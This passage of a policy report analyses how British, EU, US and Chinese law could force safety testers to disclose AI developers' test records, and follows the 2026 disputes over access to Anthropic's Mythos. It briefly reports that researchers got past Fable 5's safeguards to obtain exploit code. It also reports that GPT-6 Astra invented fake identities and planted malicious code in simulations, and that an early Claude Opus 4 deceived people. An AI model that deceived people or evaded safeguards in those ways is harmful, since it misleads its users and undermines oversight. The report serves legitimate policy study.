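| The government wants the record and the holder objects | Ministers can direct the officials who hold it | An agency needs a warrant, or police need a court order |
| A member of the public asks for the record | Freedom of information law applies, with strong exemptions | Freedom of information law does not apply |
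| An employee leaks the record | Duties of confidence apply, and sometimes official secrets law | Duties of confidence and the employment contract apply |
| The developer wants a warning | AISI's terms are unpublished, and secrecy rules may apply | The contract can require one unless a notice or warrant forbids it |

Section 19 covers private testers, which developers can easily overlook. In most countries a developer can sue a tester that volunteers the developer's secrets to an intelligence agency. In Britain section 19 would probably defeat that claim, whatever the non-disclosure agreement said. The developer would still have some influence, since a private evaluator that depends on access to models would lose clients if they learned of such a disclosure.

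The private evaluator is much better able to resist than AISI, which lacks comparable independence from the government. An intelligence agency would need a minister and a judicial commissioner to approve a warrant before hacking the evaluator, except in urgent cases. Police investigating a crime could ask a judge to order it to hand over confidential business files, and it would normally have a chance to object. Such an order need not be secret, so the developer might have time to fix some of the 12 vulnerabilities.

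An American developer might accept the difference because Britain is a close ally and AISI can draw on classified expertise that a private firm lacks. A developer in a country with tenser relations with Britain might prefer the private firm, provided its computers are at least as secure as AISI's. Either developer could divide the work, giving AISI the model for tests that need government expertise and showing the safety document only to the private firm. GCHQ could then learn from AISI how the model behaved, but to read how the developer had built the safeguards, it would have to persuade the firm or obtain a warrant.

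## The European Union: confidentiality rules and the negotiation over Mythos

UK AISI belongs to a state with powerful intelligence agencies, but the European Union has no such agency of its own. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU's small intelligence centre in Brussels analyses what national services choose to send it. The centre cannot order anyone to hand over data, so the Union has no counterpart to Section 702 or a British interception warrant. If ENISA or the EU AI Office tests a model, the main legal risk is that the test record reaches one of the 27 national governments.

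### How EU law shields the record

A protocol attached to the EU treaties makes the Union's archives inviolable and exempts its premises from search, including by member states. It applies to ENISA as well as to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If ENISA, which is based in Greece, held the standard test record, Greek police could not lawfully search its offices for the record. A Greek court would need permission from the Court of Justice of the European Union to seize ENISA's servers.

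The protocol cannot physically prevent a government from seizing files in breach of it. In July 2016, Slovenian police investigating central bank officials seized files that included documents belonging to the European Central Bank. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that Slovenia had breached the inviolability of the Union's archives, even though the files were in a national bank's building. By then, any vulnerabilities described in such files would have been long out of date.

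National courts can also openly ask the Commission for documents. In 1990 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had to give a Dutch judge inspection reports for a fraud case unless the Commission could show compelling reasons to refuse. An intelligence agency has no similar procedure for obtaining a developer's secrets.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU staff to disclose business secrets, even after they leave. EU law does not appear to have a general gateway like Britain's section 19.

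### Routes through the member states

ENISA exists largely to help national authorities, so a government is most likely to get the record through voluntary sharing by ENISA. Each member state has a seat on ENISA's management board, and the agency supports a network of national teams that respond to computer attacks. One of Spain's teams belongs to the Spanish intelligence service. If ENISA circulated the 12 vulnerabilities so that governments could protect hospitals, the intelligence service could receive them without asking. A developer can reduce this risk by letting ENISA share warnings about what the model can do, but not working prompts.

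ENISA and the Commission also use seconded national experts, who are officials on loan from member states for a few years. These experts must keep the same secrets as permanent staff, but they usually return to a ministry or agency whose officials may want to know what they saw. A developer could reasonably ask that only permanent staff read the safety document.

Member states can also spy on people who work in EU institutions. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that its intelligence service had tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, then a Greek member of the European Parliament. The protocol did not prevent this, and it would not prevent an intelligence service from hacking an ENISA tester's laptop.

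Contractors are more exposed than EU staff because they have no immunity of their own. If the Commission hired an evaluator in Paris, French intelligence could seek the prime minister's permission to monitor it. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most member states have been able to order a cloud company in another member state to produce files for a criminal case, normally within ten days. The evaluator could argue that files it held for the Commission were part of the Union's archives. But the Slovenian case concerned a central bank with a formal role in the EU system, and it is unclear whether a court would extend the ruling to a private company.

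The protocol does not bind the United States either, so an American cloud host could still receive a CLOUD Act warrant for an EU body's files.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep information they obtain while applying the Act confidential and to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk or using their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. Unlike UK AISI's memoranda, these duties are legally binding.

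Article 78's confidentiality protection has exceptions. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and the article does not override duties to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Article 78 may not apply at all when a developer gives ENISA access by agreement, since ENISA would not be using powers under the Act. The developer should therefore include a duty to delete the information in the contract.

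Under *Article 91*, the Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request could cover the safety document in the example, so a developer might have to disclose it even if no test takes place.

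*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member state representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union.

The access can go much deeper than what most voluntary testing involves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows requests for model weights, source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It does not require weights to leave the developer's servers, so the developer should propose on-site or remote inspection before the Commission sets the conditions.

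The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs of the Commission's testing, as far as is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Those logs normally help a developer see what a tester has found, so without them the developer might not learn of the 12 vulnerabilities until the Commission told it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must first assess their information security and consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object that an expert lacks the required competence or independence, but the surveillance law of the expert's home country is not obviously a valid ground for objection.

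If the Commission later opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must notify the developer and allow a week for objections before disclosing material the developer has marked confidential. This is far better notice than companies get under the secret British and American orders.

### When refusal becomes unlawful

Since 2 August 2026, a developer that refuses a formal request for access has risked a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act has no exemption for a developer that fears compelled disclosure. Such a developer could argue that the Commission asked for more than it needed, but would probably have to offer a safer form of access rather than refuse outright.

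The Act gives this power to the Commission, so a developer can lawfully decline a voluntary request from ENISA. The power may not cover pre-release access either, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Press accounts of the power conflict. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the Commission would be able to demand access from August, while The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* said the Act has no mechanism to compel an American company to share its most powerful model. Both can be right, depending on whether the model is on the European market.

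It is less clear whether a limited release puts a model on the EU market. In early June Anthropic extended Mythos to about 150 more companies in 15 countries, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. If any of them used it commercially in the EU, the Commission could argue that Mythos was already on the market there. A developer that keeps a model entirely out of Europe has a stronger case for refusing access.

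A planned European launch weakens that position in practice. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A developer that refused EU testers access in May might therefore need their cooperation in September to launch there.

### Mythos from April to September 2026

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 but limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations, most of them American, used the model to find and fix flaws in their software. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reports that UK AISI had evaluated the model before the rollout but that no EU body had access.

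*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May without success. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing.

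Under the offer, ENISA would get access only after the EU set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still discussing terms on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) therefore wrongly listed ENISA among the organisations that lost access.

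In June the Commission had to negotiate with both Washington and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, argued that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). She also raised access directly with the Trump administration.

Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not have the newer version, 5.1. An insider said that UK AISI did not have 5.1 either, so ENISA's lack of it is weak evidence that the EU was especially distrusted.

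The limit to defensive use also affects what information ENISA is likely to hold. If it mainly uses Mythos to look for flaws in European software, its most sensitive findings will be about European systems, and it would know of fewer ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the tester in the running example.

### OpenAI's earlier access

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access in May to a model that could find and exploit software flaws, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, made the offer in a letter. Schaefer identified the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber and reported that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments, along with security briefings from its engineers.

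ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra before its access to Mythos 5 became public, according to Newman's (2026) *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

Both developers are American and would have faced the same European laws. OpenAI's decision is therefore evidence that those laws did not make access unacceptable. It does not prove that Anthropic was wrong to be more cautious, because the models differed and the US government may have had stronger objections to sharing Mythos.

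### Reasons given and reasons inferred

According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, Anthropic repeatedly said it limited the release because Mythos is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities and could therefore be misused. New Glasswing partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they received access. The concern about misuse and the security requirements applied to companies as well as governments, and neither depended on what a European state could compel.

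The American government's position is also well reported, though partly through unnamed sources. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic treated clearance from Washington as a condition of giving foreign governments access. A source told Bloomberg that any final decision on the EU would probably need American approval, according to The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026). The June order made that obstacle explicit, but Anthropic had already kept the EU out for two months.

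Other explanations are outsiders' inferences. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic might want to minimise leaks and bureaucracy, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with UK AISI. The Next Web guessed that the June talks had stalled over data sovereignty, the sharing of findings with member states and which systems to test, but acknowledged that the parties had not revealed what they disagreed on. Of these guesses, the one about member states is closest to a concern about compelled disclosure.

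No party appears to have publicly cited a European surveillance law as an obstacle. Anthropic may have raised the subject privately, since it declined to comment on the terms in June and on the access in September. But on the public evidence, a developer cannot use the Mythos delay as a precedent for refusing an EU body access because of surveillance law.

### Europe's worry about the developer

The EU was also concerned about exposing its own systems. Dubois and Murgia reported that the two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to those systems while European bodies used Mythos. To find flaws in a government network, a model has to read its code or connect to it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold a list of European vulnerabilities, which American authorities could try to obtain.

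The Commission and ENISA are working with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, on a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine. It is unclear where the models would run. If the platform only connects to a developer's servers, European code could still reach the developer. If it hosts the models, the code can stay in Europe, but the developer would have to hand over the weights.

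## When the developer's own government decides who may test

A developer may refuse a foreign tester access because its own government has ordered or asked it to, even if the developer has no objection to the tester's home law. The US government did both in 2026, with its June directive to Anthropic and its later request about UK AISI.

### Early access for the US government

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified testing process. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted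 partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order does not mention foreign testers, but if UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has to wait for American officials, who can take up to 30 days. If a developer finished a model on 1 September and planned to release it on 15 October, a full 30-day wait would leave the British testers 14 days instead of 44.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer could lawfully let British testers start on the first day. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises the arrangement as a "preview before the preview", with criteria that no outsider can see. If access is delayed, a foreign tester that doesn't know whether a model is "covered" cannot tell whether the delay is due to the framework or to the developer.

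### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

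Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic thought the alarm was misplaced because its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

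Christakis (2026) notes in *The Anthropic episode* that UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The directive covered foreign organisations as well as individuals, so the institute would have needed a licence to continue. Even an American evaluator would have had to exclude any employee who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident.

The directive restricted use of the models, whereas a surveillance law puts a tester's records at risk. In the running example, the directive would have stopped the tester from returning to the model to check whether the developer's patches for the 12 vulnerabilities worked. It would probably not have affected the 5,000 transcripts, because the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention their outputs.

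### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

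The second provision is the closest the directive came to a concern about compelled disclosure, because it addresses the risk of a foreign intelligence service obtaining the technology. But the provision targets a short list of adversaries, and the letter applied it to all foreigners. Lutnick did not explain how a British or French user might pass the models to Chinese or Russian intelligence.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A tester in London sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay in the United States. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now.

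Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's most likely reply, that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to a vast number of questions. The essay points out that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument is weaker still for a tester with 5,000 transcripts, which is very little material for copying a leading model.

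The government would have a better case if a developer gave a foreign tester the weights, which, according to the essay, would probably count as a release of technology. An American developer considering that should get export-control advice first, even though in May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a Biden-era rule on exporting weights.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful. The directive's legal weakness did little to protect Anthropic's freedom to choose its testers in June, because the company could not have obtained a ruling in 90 minutes and would have risked prosecution by ignoring the letter.

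Christakis argues that the directive treated foreigners differently from Americans because of the legal tool the government used, although many European politicians took it as an attack on Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, but they had no equally quick way to order that for users in the United States. His argument is persuasive because the government seems to have been willing for Americans to lose access too. If he is right, the directive was not a judgement about any foreign country's laws, even though it barred every foreigner.

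### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and for their foreign employees. Lutnick also noted in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

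The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised designated US officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. It no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could use it. ENISA, which had been promised access through Project Glasswing, was among those still waiting.

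OpenAI received no such directive, but in late June it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of partners whose details it gave to the authorities, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) doubts that such cooperation is voluntary when the government can impose export controls at short notice on a developer that declines.

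The government's role grew in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now required government approval under a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, but their account fits the approved list for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6.

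The same month, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June directive and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). That process did not require the department to consider how excluding foreign testers would weaken safety testing.

### Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did receive the model.

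Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quoted the Cabinet Office's reply that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In the week of the launch, the institute was testing OpenAI's new Astra model, whose hacking ability OpenAI classified as "critical".

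Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the White House had followed the same policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

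Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, but Anthropic declined to comment. The request therefore probably explains why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the September news as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but Stan's account names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

UK AISI's work on Astra does not contradict the official's account. The request concerned the order of testing, so American officials may have finished with Astra before UK AISI began. OpenAI may also have felt freer to ignore Washington than Anthropic, which had two models forced offline by the government less than three months earlier.

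On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times wrote that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the government. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for international regulation. Developers' cooperation with the institute remained voluntary.

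### Was the developer free to say yes?

A tester's home law may not explain a refusal if the developer could not have granted access anyway. Whether Anthropic could give UK AISI access changed several times in 2026.

| Period | What the US government had done | Could Anthropic have given UK AISI access? |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | No known restriction | Yes, and UK AISI tested the first Mythos |
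| 2 to 12 June | Announced a voluntary framework for early US access | Yes |
| 12 to 30 June | Required a licence for foreign nationals | Only with a licence |
| July and August | Lifted the controls, but reportedly approved partner lists | Legally yes, but perhaps not without consulting officials |
| September to 11 October | Asked for US review first | Legally yes, at the risk of new controls |
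| After 11 October | Reportedly withdrew the request | Yes |

The exact start of the British request is unknown, so it may belong partly in the July and August row. The table also shows why the wording of a refusal matters. In mid-June Anthropic could accurately have told UK AISI that it was not allowed to share Fable 5. In September it could accurately have said only that it had chosen to comply with a request, and the institute could reasonably have asked the company to reconsider.

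British surveillance law does not fit this pattern, because it stayed the same throughout and applied equally to Mythos 5.1 and Astra. If GCHQ's powers had been the obstacle, an American review would not have removed it, because GCHQ could obtain the record just as easily afterwards.

The stated reasons for the request do not depend on British intelligence or surveillance law. A wish to secure American systems first would justify delaying access even for a tester in a country with no intelligence service, but only until those systems are patched. "Because they're American companies" is a claim about who is entitled to access the models first. The reported accounts of the request do not mention what British law could compel.

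The other governments did not respond as if their own laws were the problem either. The Cabinet Office stressed its cooperation with industry. After the June directive, a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Neither response included an offer to limit what intelligence agencies could take from a tester, which would have been the natural answer to a complaint about compelled disclosure.

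A refused tester can look for similar signs in its own case. If the developer turns away testers from every foreign country at once, or grants access as soon as an American review ends, the developer's own government is the likelier cause of the refusal. A developer worried about disclosure should be interested if the tester offers to keep fewer records or to work on the developer's servers. If no such offer makes a difference, the refusal probably has another cause.

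The developer may not be able to explain its refusal, because the Commerce Department sends letters like the one of 12 June to individual companies in confidence. The public read that one only because Bloomberg obtained it. A developer can also have both reasons, or use a government request as an excuse for a refusal it already wanted to make.

### Chinese limits on sharing with foreigners

Chinese authorities have comparable powers over Chinese developers. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and technical data as well as goods. It applies when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual, so it resembles the American rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

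A separate catalogue lists technologies that Chinese companies may export only with a licence. In August 2020 officials added some AI technologies to it, including speech recognition and algorithms that recommend content to users. The change gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of the video app TikTok.

These rules were not written for safety testing. A foreign tester that only sends prompts learns no more about the underlying technology than a customer does, so a Chinese developer could argue that it needs no licence. The developer would have more reason to apply for one before sharing source code, unpublished weights or documents about how it trained the model. As under the American rules, the government has a stronger claim to control deeper access.

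Officials can also discourage contact informally. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Such advice could keep a developer away from UK AISI or CAISI without any published rule. It is unclear whether Beijing has ever told a developer to refuse a foreign tester, so the American request in September has no confirmed Chinese equivalent.

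Foreign testers often do not need a Chinese developer's permission to test its models, because many Chinese companies publish their weights. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 by downloading them and running them on its own servers. But testers can do this only after a model is released, and they still need the developer's consent, and possibly the Chinese government's, to see internal safety documents.

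## Which countries' testers developers have accepted, and the reasons they gave

The US government's involvement explains some of the delays in 2026, but developers had been choosing their own testers since 2023. American developers have let the US and British governments, the EU's cybersecurity agency and several private groups test their models, but the clearest refusals concern China.

| Tester | Developers | When | Access | Purpose given |
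|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US government) | OpenAI and Anthropic, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Agreements from August 2024 and May 2026 | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Measuring national security risks |
| UK AISI (British government) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Microsoft also has an agreement | Since the summit of November 2023, with an interruption in September 2026 | Unreleased models; some OpenAI models with cyber safeguards disabled | Measuring capabilities and the risk of misuse |
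| ENISA (EU) | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra; Mythos 5 for defensive use only | Finding and fixing software flaws |
| AI Safety Institute (Japanese government) | Anthropic | October 2025 | Cooperation on testing methods; pre-release access unclear | Improving evaluations |
| METR (private, US) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Since 2023 | Unreleased models, and sometimes answers about internal results | Testing whether models can act on their own |
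| Apollo Research (private, UK) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Since 2024 | Early versions of models | Testing whether models deceive their users or developers |

It is less clear how much pre-release access the governments of Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India have had. Some of their testers have worked on models they could test without special permission. In November 2024, for example, Singapore joined the United States and Britain in a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published.

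### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements in May 2026. NIST announced that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

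The main reason given was national security. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the new agreements to officials' alarm at Mythos' hacking ability and to the administration's July 2025 promise to vet models for such risks. Microsoft said it wanted to work with government scientists on tests that "probe unexpected behaviors", and to build shared datasets and procedures for running them.

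The developers knew that other agencies would be involved. Evaluators from across the government regularly give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had also invited two White House officials in about April 2026 to help manage the centre. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked developers to withhold their models from UK AISI.

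### UK AISI's access since 2023

At the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers and several governments agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the developers had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute test an unreleased model. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico that developers could not go through burdensome procedures in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

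In June 2024 Anthropic announced that UK AISI, a British government body, had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American government counterpart under an agreement between the two. No legal order required the sharing, and Anthropic presented it as a normal part of the process. The two institutes later tested an unreleased model together, and NIST lists this test among several joint projects.

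UK AISI tested the first Mythos in April 2026 but did not receive Mythos 5.1 in September, while the White House was asking for American review first. Kelly suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September, were also affected, though neither company confirmed this. Washington dropped the request in October, a change that covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Butcher, *The Telegraph* credited the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

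OpenAI has given the AI Security Institute much more access than an ordinary account provides. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models had to break into a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that, in earlier simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects in 29.2% of runs.

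A successful run leaves a record of how to carry out the attack, which an intelligence agency might find useful even after the developer has strengthened the public model's safeguards.

### Private testers

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit. The team tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used METR since.

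Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in testing whether AI models pursue hidden aims. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice when it released the finished model. A developer that had refused Apollo access because of British surveillance powers would not have received that warning.

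METR and Apollo are both in countries whose governments can compel disclosure. Prosecutors could subpoena METR's files, and British intelligence could seek a warrant to hack Apollo. The two leading American developers have worked with the two groups despite these powers.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions where it does not offer its products. One reason it gave was that such companies could be forced to disclose information. The rule also covers customers who use Anthropic's models through a cloud service. The Decoder, drawing partly on the *Financial Times*, reported that the rule applied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, took effect immediately, and was the first of its kind from a major American AI company.

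Anthropic already barred use from inside those countries, but some Chinese companies had kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere, including a growing number in Singapore. Anthropic argued that laws in such countries can force firms to share data and cooperate with intelligence agencies. It also feared that these firms would use its models to build tools for rival militaries, or train their own models on the answers.

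The first argument resembles Mannheimer Swartling's reading of the Chinese intelligence law, under which the duty to help can extend to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. The other two concern what a customer might choose to do, so they would justify the rule even if no Chinese official ever demanded anything. The rule is therefore only partly based on compelled disclosure, although it is the clearest public example of exclusion on that ground.

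The rule was written for customers, but a tester that cannot hold an ordinary account is unlikely to get a model with reduced safeguards. An evaluator in Singapore would be barred if a Beijing company owned 60% of it but allowed if the company owned 40%. But a 40% owner might appoint the evaluator's managers or have access to its files, and could then obtain the test record as easily as a 60% owner.

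Indirect ownership can be harder to judge. If a Beijing company owns 80% of a Luxembourg holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore evaluator, multiplying the stakes gives 48%, just below the limit. But the Beijing company has a majority at each step, so it probably controls the evaluator. A developer adopting a similar rule for testers should consider control as well as shares.

An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company would lose business to competitors, and the estimated cost was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This loss makes it hard to dismiss the stated security reasons as a cover for commercial advantage, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying its models.

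### The Chinese request for Mythos

The other prominent refusal took place at a private meeting in Singapore in spring 2026. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and the company refused, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had organised the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, an unofficial discussion often used to prepare for talks between governments.

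The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. If they were right, Anthropic had received something close to a government request, and it hardly mattered whether Chinese law could later compel the think tank to cooperate.

Anthropic does not appear to have given a public reason for this refusal. Its policy of limiting Mythos to selected organisations would have been enough to exclude the think tank, whatever its nationality.

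It is also unclear whether the think tank wanted to test the model's safety or just use it. The case is good evidence that Anthropic would not share its most sensitive model with a body close to the Chinese state, but weak evidence that the National Intelligence Law was the reason. The ownership rule is a better precedent for a developer that wants to refuse a Chinese tester because of compelled disclosure.

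### Testing the explanation

American developers have not treated a government's legal power to obtain test records as enough to disqualify a tester. OpenAI let UK AISI test models with their cyber safeguards disabled, even though the institute's officials can share a developer's secrets with GCHQ under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act.

American developers' acceptance of CAISI is a weaker test of the argument that intelligence and surveillance laws justify refusing foreign testers. The US government can already demand documents from an American developer directly, so sharing them with an American tester adds less risk. A French or Chinese developer accepting CAISI would be a better test.

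One could reasonably reply that Britain's power matters less because Britain is unlikely to use it against an American company. But the objection to a Chinese tester then becomes that the developer expects the Chinese government to use the information against the developer or its country. The legal power is only one way that government might get the information.

Anthropic's list of excluded countries fits this second version better. The United States treats all four countries as adversaries. Anthropic offered Claude in Vietnam when the rule took effect, although Vietnam is a one-party state without independent courts, and its 2018 cybersecurity law requires online services to give police user data on request. If the rule had depended only on what governments can compel, it would have been hard to leave Vietnam off the list.

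Refusing a Chinese tester keeps Chinese intelligence from getting information through that tester, but it may still be able to steal the model weights themselves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told *The Guardian* in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher.

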